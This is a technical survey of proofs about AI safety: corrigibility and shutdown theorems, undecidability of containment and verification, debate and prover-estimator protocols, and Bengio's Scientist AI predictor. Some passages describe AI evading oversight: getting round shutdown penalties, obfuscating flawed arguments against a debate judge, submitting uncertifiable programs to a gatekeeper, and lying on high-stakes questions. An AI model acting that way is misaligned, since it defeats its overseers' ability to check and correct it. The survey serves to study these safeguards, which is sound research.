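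A third theorem extends the result to many rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves. It applies only if each margin is larger than 2*B*_max*γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *B*_max is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by *B*. The smallest margin is always less than *α*₄, while *B*_max is always more than 4*α*₄, so the condition can hold only if *γ* is below 1/9. The assistant must therefore value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Even when this condition holds, the bound multiplies the error by more than 400 million over ten rounds. The theorem avoids the trade-off Thornley warned of between patience and shutdownability by covering only agents with almost no patience.

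The theorem also assumes that every copy inherits the five utilities. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can alter the copies, no program can decide in every case whether one of them will ever misbehave. A program can feasibly check a fixed number of steps, however.

Soares and colleagues had rejected this general approach ten years earlier. They argued that penalties for deception and for blocking the switch give a clever agent a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalties do not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Nayebi's weights answer part of this objection, since no gain on the task can outweigh a recognised violation, but they do not address violations that the definitions miss.

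### Would a corrigible machine be Friendly?

Nayebi proves that, in the single-round game, corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. A machine with a harmful task can wait for approval from a supervisor who approves everything, while another machine can do a great deal of good without ever asking for approval. To show that the five utilities lead to a good result, Nayebi also has to assume that the human says "off" whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutting down is not harmful on average.

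On one view, corrigibility is the wrong target, because Yudkowsky's 2001 definition concerns benefit to people, whereas a corrigible machine benefits whoever controls it. Hibbard feared that a wealthy organisation would define "good" to suit itself, and that fear applies more strongly to a machine that lets its owners correct it however they like. A Friendly machine might also sometimes have to disobey, like the driverless car that refuses to let a toddler switch it off.

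Others think corrigibility is the part of Friendliness that people need first. Soares and colleagues thought that failing to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to abandon a project. The makers of a corrigible machine can get its goal wrong, notice, and try again, which makes Yudkowsky's problem of translating human intentions much less daunting. Christiano goes further. *The Veto Variable* describes how training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state to which a system tends to return after small disturbances. A roughly corrigible machine would help people find its remaining faults and become more corrigible as a result.

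The second view is more convincing as a plan for developers who don't yet know how to write a good goal, if the people who control the switch are competent and decent. The plan also requires corrigibility to survive each round of correction and self-modification, which is the fourth requirement set out in 2015. Utility indifference provably fails that requirement, POST doesn't guarantee it, and Nayebi assumes it. Holtman's proof comes closest to meeting it, but only in worlds where nothing attacks the safety layer.

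## Proofs that safety cannot be decided in general

Nayebi's result that no program can always tell whether an altered copy will misbehave is one of several related impossibility theorems. Most of them build on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some writers conclude from these theorems that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI safe, which would rule out provably Friendly AI.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

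The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that a program *H* could. Then someone could write a program *D* that takes any program *p* and uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own code. *D* then runs forever if *p* would stop, and stops if *p* would run forever. Given its own code, *D* would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

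In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. "Never outputs a forbidden command" is such a property, so it is undecidable. The theorem doesn't apply to "has fewer than 100 lines", which is not semantic and which a computer can easily check.

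The proof turns a test for the property into a solution of the halting problem. It assumes that a program that never gives any output lacks the property, and that some program *q* has it. (If the program with no output has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged.) For any program *T* and input *I*, there is a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, discards the result, and then behaves like *q*. If *T* stops, the new program has the property. If *T* never stops, the new program never gives any output, so it lacks the property. A test that was correct in every case would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

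### A program that does harm if another program stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give the best-known version of this argument for AI. They suppose that a function Harm(*R*, *D*) determines whether a program *R* will harm people when given the data *D*. They then construct a program, HaltHarm, that runs a program *T* on an input *I* in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. They conclude that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is "incomputable".

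This conclusion depends on the paper's definition of containment, which requires a controller to stop every program that would do harm and allow every program that would not. A controller that blocks everything is easy to write and prevents all harm, but it makes the AI useless. The theorem therefore rules out only a controller that makes neither kind of mistake. It also concerns predicting harm before a program runs, whereas a controller could let HaltHarm run and step in when it calls the harmful routine. The main difficulty is recognising harm in time when it does not come from a labelled routine.

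Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can run any program on data as complex as the state of the world. They argue that formal verification is useless at this scale because it works only for restricted classes of programs, and that people will at best have to accept a small but positive error rate.

### One test for all programs, or one program with a proof

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published the following month by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the standard reply. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every program, but an engineer only needs to know about one program and may choose which one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and people have verified whole operating systems. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every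 mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

Whether a single program is safe is always decidable. The program is either safe or not, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer. The engineer still has to find out which one does, and can do so by writing the program and its safety proof together.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" problem to show how hard such questions are, but it has since come to support the reply. Among very simple idealised computers with *n* internal states that start with a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No program can identify it for every *n*, and in 2021 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The busy beaver was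 the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues had named as the leading candidate, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. But the difficulty grows very quickly with *n*, and the six-state record holder they mention runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence runs arbitrary programs, since engineers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and a machine that ran programs at random would hardly count as superintelligent. CSER accepts that complex programs can still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. Its reply shows that the theorem does not rule out a safety proof for a superintelligence, but it does not show that anyone can find one.

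### Building the guarantee in

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, turn this reply into a method. They call a model aligned if a judge function *J*(*i*, *o*) approves its output *o* for every input *i*. They accept that no program can decide this for arbitrary models, but designers can start with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combine them using operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many models, each with a proof that it is aligned.

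The simplest design from Melo and colleagues is a filter that runs the model and passes the output to *J*. If *J* rejects the output, the filter returns a stock answer that *J* accepts. The combined system is aligned whatever model is inside, as long as that model always stops. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations. An AI agent that calls a network in a loop might not, so they suggest adding a step counter that forces the agent into a final state.

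They also say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but halting alone is not enough. A model could, given a number *n*, run *T* for *n* steps and produce a forbidden output only if *T* has stopped by then. This model would halt on every input, but it would be aligned exactly if *T* never stops. Their claim holds only because they also limit the input to *L* bits, so a computer could in principle try all 2^*L* possibilities. With 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, there are already more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

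The filter avoids this search because it checks only the outputs that occur. Whether it works then depends on the judge, *J*. Melo and colleagues say that defining *J* is the main practical difficulty, and that a decidable system may still be misaligned. They offer a good solution to the second of Yudkowsky's four problems for a fixed machine, but do not address the third.

### All finite machines at once

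*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) partly responds to Melo and colleagues. It defines a program as aligned if its input-output behaviour belongs to a chosen set of safe behaviours. The paper argues that restricting attention to finite machines does not help, because of a theorem about first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem states that no program can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

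The proof describes a computation as a finite grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other. For any program, one can write a logical sentence that is true of some finite grid if and only if the program halts. A procedure that could certify any safety property across all possible finite hardware would therefore solve the halting problem.

The standard reply also applies to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which rules out a single procedure for deciding all sentences but not a proof of a particular sentence. For example, one can prove that every finite queue has a last person without inspecting any queues. The paper acknowledges that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite system, although the search may take too long to be practical. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

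The paper also claims a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy", which says that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a certificate that it will stay safe. The paper bases this on its theorem about self-modification, but that theorem assumes that the rewriting procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A sound procedure that accepts only rewrites with safety proofs never does this, so the theorem does not apply to it. The dichotomy also has a simple counterexample. If version *t* of a program always prints 2*t*, its behaviour keeps changing, but its output is provably always even. The dichotomy is therefore false and does not rule out Yudkowsky's proposal of a provable invariant.

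The paper also proves a result about finite tests. At each stage *t*, a machine can behave well on inputs 0 to *t* and badly on all later ones. If testers try only inputs 0 to *t* then, the machine passes every time but is never safe. This is a sound warning about predictable tests, but it does not affect a verifier that reads the code and checks a proof about all inputs.

### Gatekeepers for programs written by an AI

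*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each program written by an AI assistant may run. An engineer who needs a safe program can choose one that is easy to prove safe, but the gatekeeper cannot choose which programs the assistant submits. The gatekeeper has one finite rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

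Pérez-Acle does not define alignment as a whole, but considers three separate rules:

| Rule | Can a correct rulebook cover every violation? | Can one cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

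A safety violation has a certificate, the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden action. Safe behaviour has no such certificate in general, because the next step might always be the forbidden action. Confidentiality is harder, because a program that has published less with one secret than with the other may be leaking information or may just be slow. Under the response rule, the gatekeeper can't tell a request that will never get an answer from one that is taking a long time. Pérez-Acle proves a general principle behind these cases, that a rulebook can exactly cover a category of visible behaviour only if, for every program in the category, some finite record of events is enough to establish that it belongs there.

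A gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether even a short, readable program is safe. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe, the forbidden action, if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

For every correct rulebook, there is also a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook can't certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't provide that certificate, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe.

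A time limit of *T* steps makes all three rules decidable. But for some programs, a gatekeeper that is always right must run for about *T* steps. Otherwise a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. In the worst case, checking the code in advance is therefore no faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs.

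The standard reply still applies. The gatekeeper can require a proof with each program and refuse any program without one, although this means refusing some safe programs. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point in a final theorem: the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose. A hostile AI might do that, but a gatekeeper that requires valid proofs would refuse its programs.

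### Claims that go beyond the proofs

Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, aims to show in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no set of guardrails can reliably protect a chatbot. Vassilev calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones. The main theorem is that for any checker, there is a truth about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev infers that every policy will let some harmful prompts through.

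The unverifiable truth in the proof has the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". For a large *n*, this is true of almost all prompts. Suppose a checker could prove this for some forbidden prompt when *n* is a billion. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs, find such a prompt and output it. Writing down one billion takes about 30 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so the whole program is far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts what the checker proved.

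The argument is standard in the theory of computation, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether a policy forbids it. The theorem holds even for a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". That policy forbids infinitely many prompts, yet a one-line program enforces it perfectly. Vassilev's informal point is better. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief. The policy's words do not settle such cases, which is a problem of specification.

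In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Jasper Yao makes the broader claim that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. The opening proof, the "Enumeration Paradox", is a verbal argument. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour, and that teaching a machine to be safe requires comprehensive examples of the safety rules, which nobody could produce without such a list. But machine learning is designed to generalise from incomplete examples, and the same argument would show that no machine can learn to recognise cats. The paradox cannot settle the real question of whether safe behaviour generalises reliably enough.

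Yao presents a series of theorems as confirmation. One, which is correct and fairly standard, concerns a policy that is safe on an *m*-bit input exactly when a logical formula is true. Checking that the policy is always safe means checking that the formula is always true. That problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. This is a worst-case result about arbitrary policies, so the standard reply applies. Yao says that the problem stays hard if some errors are allowed, but the proof only works for error rates below 2^(−*m*). At the rate of one in a billion that Yao expects society to demand, the proof covers inputs of at most 29 bits, and an ordinary computer could try all of the roughly 537 million possible 29-bit inputs.

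Another theorem states that the safe settings of a neural network have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. The proof fails because it relies on a safety margin that varies continuously with the settings. If a network's margin is above the required minimum, sufficiently small changes to its settings keep it above the minimum, so all nearby networks are also safe and the safe set has positive measure. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, which also suggests that the measure is not zero.

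Several of the other results depend on similar assumptions, so they do not support the verbal argument. One assumes as an axiom that the safe set is too thin for training to reach. Another concludes that safe functions are extremely rare because it counts exactly one function as safe.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, conclude from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. They propose that AI agents with different goals should keep one another in check. But undecidability does not imply misalignment. Pérez-Acle's program that searches forever for its own certificate is safe, even though no correct rulebook of the kind it searches can certify it. In the paper's experiments, ten ethical debates among language models, openly available models changed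 their opinions more readily than proprietary ones when other agents argued against them. This shows that the open models are easier to influence, but it does not show that a mixed population of AIs is safer.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In 2025, Nayebi, who designed the corrigible agent with five ranked utilities, also published complexity bounds on agreement between humans and AI. *N* agents, some human and some artificial, count as "aligned" if they exchange messages until their estimates for each of *M* objectives differ by at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, the communication required grows with both *M* and *N*, no matter how intelligent the agents are or how much computing power they have.

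Some results are positive. Ideally rational agents can reach agreement, but the time within which they are guaranteed to do so grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, about 10³⁰ situations are possible. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages may need far longer.

The standard reply does not refute these bounds, because Nayebi does not claim that agreement is undecidable. But they are worst-case bounds, and designers can make agreement easier to reach by requiring it on fewer things. Nayebi similarly concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a small set of objectives. The bounds measure only how hard agreement is to reach, and people and machines could agree on something harmful.

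### No single ranking of outcomes

Choosing a program carefully does not get around the impossibility theorems in Eckersley's 2019 paper, because they apply to every machine that ranks all outcomes from worst to best. They come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that many people find plausible:

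1. Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
3. For any well-off group, there is a larger, badly off group such that giving everyone in both the same welfare, at a level somewhere in between, would be at least as good.
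4. If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

Suppose the population in the first principle is a million people with welfare 100. Raising their welfare to 101 and adding a billion people with welfare 1 is no worse, by the second principle. Giving everyone welfare 2 instead is at least as good by the third principle, if the added group is large enough. Raising everyone to 3 is better by the fourth, so the final population is better than the original. But a life at welfare 3 is barely worth living, so by the first principle the original population is at least as good as the final one. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no complete ranking satisfies all four principles.

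A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must violate at least one of the principles. Learning the function from people does not help, because the result is still a complete ranking. One response is to give up a principle, as some philosophers do when they accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a disputed view into a machine that makes decisions about people's lives, and concludes that these machines should not have a utility function in the strict sense.

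Eckersley proposes letting the machine be unsure instead. One way is to use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, as the preferences of Thornley's agents do. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must be left open, because if only one were, the others would settle it. The machine could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of violating each must sum to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of *k* comparisons, at least one must be 1/*k* or more.

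Uncertainty about the right utility function is not enough by itself to escape the theorem. Dewey's value learner averages the possible utility functions, and the average is again a complete ranking. The machine also needs a different decision rule. It might act only if one option is clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley also considers doing nothing, choosing at random and searching for a better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Asking a person may not solve the problem, since the person's own choices can form the same cycle.

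Eckersley ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower others in "all or almost all cases". The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither is exact enough to prove or refute. Eckersley acknowledges that "almost all" still needs a definition, and so do "powerful" and "disempower".

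## Theorems about honest answers

A machine that only answers questions doesn't need a ranking of outcomes, so Eckersley's theorems don't apply to it. It is also easier to define a true answer than an outcome that is good for people. Two research programmes therefore aim to guarantee truthful answers and leave decisions to people or to a separate program. One has two AIs debate each other, and the other trains an AI to predict the world without giving it preferences about what happens.

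### A weak judge and a strong prover

An AI that knows more than its users will give answers they can't check directly. Computer scientists study this problem in *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) repeats a textbook example. A prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two wallets have different colours. The verifier hides the wallets, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours can always answer correctly, but a bluffer has to guess each time. A bluffer has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds, so the verifier can be confident that the colours differ without seeing them.

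Carlson proposed questioning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this way to check that it is safe, and knew of no way to build a provably safe AGI or to prove that an AGI is safe. In one version, each rule in the machine's control program gets a prime number, and each behaviour gets the product of the primes of the rules behind it. In a toy robot, the check "Is task ethical?" has the number 31, and the path to it has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. The verifier can tell whether a behaviour involved the check by dividing the behaviour's number by 31. But a product does not record order, so a robot that ran the check after acting would get the same number as one that ran it before. The number also doesn't show whether the check gave the right answer. Carlson accepts that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely, and calls the methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety.

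Interactive proofs are powerful for problems with exact definitions. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length *n* of the question, such as *n*³. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with *memory* that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. A program with 100 bits of memory can count through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁰. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning an all-powerful prover.

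Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem fails when the verifier has to rely on a "black box", such as human judgement, that it can consult but not analyse. Adding a second prover with the opposite interest avoids this problem.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AIs, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who has said the most useful true things. One side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about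 Alaska and Bali.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem about debates in which a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge. For every problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses the known fact that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a question about a game: is there a first move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a next move for Alice, and so on, until a quick check declares her the winner? Alice can always win if the true answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

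Counting primes shows how the debate narrows. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to support her total by splitting it in two, and Bob picks which half to pursue.

1. Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second.
2. Alice claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges 13 to 16.
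3. Alice claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges 15 and 16.
4. Alice claims that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only adds two numbers at each step and checks one number for primality at the end. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred splits would be enough. If Alice had said "six" at the start, her count for every half would have been correct and Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

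In a large debate, however, Alice has to know all these counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps to count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰. The theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power and limits only the judge. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

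According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads only on the order of log *n* bits of the transcript, where *n* is the length of the question. Under this bound, doubling the length of the question adds only a fixed number of bits to the judge's reading.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit this. Suppose *x* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors up to √*x* into ten intervals and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten statements is false, but not which. If he guesses, he is wrong nine times out of ten, and even if he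 guesses right, Alice splits that interval into ten more. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They note that obfuscation had arisen naturally in earlier experiments.

The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then has to find one bad step in the finished text, and the judge checks that step. An argument that tests every possible factor of a 2,048-bit number would have about 10³⁰⁸ steps, so Alice can't write it out.

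These protocols are called doubly efficient because both the judge and the honest debater can be fast. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a problem that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory to solve, the debaters need on the order of *T* log *T* steps and the judge *S* log *T*. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*. A model could draft a long legal contract, for example, and a person would need to assess only a small, fixed number of sentences. A further theorem allows for people who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked its proof in Lean.

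This theorem applies only if the model can spell out its reasoning in steps that careful people could have judged, given enough time, so it doesn't cover a model that is right for reasons it can't put into words.

### Betting on the weak point

In the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, Alice still gives a short, branching argument. When she splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick one sub-claim and bet that his estimate is too high or too low, and that sub-claim becomes the next topic. She earns points if Bob's estimates for the parts don't fit his earlier estimate for the whole and she has bet in the right direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

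In the example with ten intervals, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's ten statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each statement a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that *x* is not prime. Suppose Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them. She gains 0.1 if the statement is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She can't tell which statement is false either, so she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average, and hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her.

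The general theorem has two parts. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob not much more complex than Alice keeps her from profiting on average. If Alice is honest and can answer all her own sub-claims, she can secure a positive payoff against any Bob, but only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

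Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If exactly a quarter of them, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of 100 deductions that all have to be right is much more fragile. If exactly one deduction, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is again certain to fail, so *ρ* is 100.

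The value of *ρ* is never more than *q*, because a conclusion goes wrong only if at least one of its *q* sub-claims does. But the protocol saves work only if *ρ* is much smaller than *q*. An honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of just 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, that is 1/4,096. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*), which is about 10 billion for ten sub-claims.

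Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if nearly all questions have stable arguments with answerable sub-claims, Alice answers correctly at equilibrium with a probability above 1 − 5*ε*. With the same *ρ* and *d*, a 95% guarantee requires such arguments for all but about one question in 410,000. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's claim even if it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe.

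An earlier version of the paper defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake and are now co-authors.

### What training may not deliver

Debate theorems describe the best strategies in a game, but a trained network may not play them. The 2025 theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice, not that training will find one. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

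The theorems also count the judge's verdict as correct by definition. A judge who thought that 15 was prime would have given Alice the win in the first example. The game assumes that each side plays only to win, but a network that learned some other goal in training might not object to a lie that served that goal. This matters in the 2023 scheme because, after training, no human judges the debates and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

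The 95% in the example is an average over questions, so a model could reach it by answering nearly everything correctly while misleading people on the few questions where a lie does the most damage. A debate theorem is a good reason to choose one training game over another, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be honest.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Debate rewards models for winning, which gives them a reason to persuade. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove that reason with Scientist AI, an idea that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit in Montreal, LawZero, to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to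 please people makes them "care" about the effects of their own answers, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains the mathematics. Its Predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). It may have to predict what liars and schemers will do, but it isn't supposed to lie or scheme itself.

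The training data present measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as "communication acts", records that somebody said something. The data might state, for example, that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate, unobserved variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. The Predictor has to infer which facts would explain why people said what they did, whereas a language model trained to continue text learns to predict what they would say next.

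Its target is the Bayesian posterior, *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ), where *P*₀ is the prior, which assigns probabilities before any evidence, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely in advance, and a forecaster is right 80% of the time. If the dataset shows that this forecaster announced rain, the posterior probability of rain is 80%. The training objective *J* must satisfy *J*(*P*ₙ) = 0 and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every other *Q*, so only the exact posterior gets a perfect score.

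Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the kind of model and the data, and not on the effects of giving them. An honest answer in this sense can still be false, because *P*ₙ itself is wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. The paper also lists requirements for sorting the data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

### Shuffling the future

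Accuracy alone would not keep a predictor from steering the world, because some predictions make themselves true. The paper's example is a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever chance the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is perfectly accurate, so the predictor could steer the marker to any position.

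*Consequence-invariance* is meant to prevent this. Informally, it requires that training never reward or select a predictor for what happens after it gives its answers. Developers can still ask it to predict consequences, but they can't keep whichever version has the best effects once people use it. For example, a company that kept the version that sold best would break the rule.

The formal definition uses shuffles, which exchange possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*) for every shuffle *σ*. On the number line, one shuffle swaps left and right. An invariant predictor that favours a step to the right at −3 must therefore favour a step to the left equally strongly at +3, and at 0 it must give each direction a probability of 50%. It can't drive the marker to +5 from all three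 positions, because that would require favouring a step to the right at each of them. It could still drive the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves that goal unchanged. The protection this definition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

The exact posterior is provably consequence-invariant, because it is computed from the prior and past data, and a shuffle changes neither. Consequence invariance doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that always outputs 50% also has it. A half-trained network will almost certainly lack it, so Bengio and colleagues require it only of the objective and the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

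### Counting the dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so the main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training produces. In the proposed system, designers name a harmful event *H*, and a guardrail uses the Predictor itself to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the log-odds of *H*. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so going from 1% to 2% raises it by about 0.7. If the estimated rise reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place still raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a set limit, as measured by *P*ₙ.

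The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their score on *J*. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. Then at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

In each band the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall share is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The authors describe the theorem as algebraic if *C* exists. Consequence-invariance is part of the informal argument that *C* is small, since training has no direct signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors, but the proof doesn't use it.

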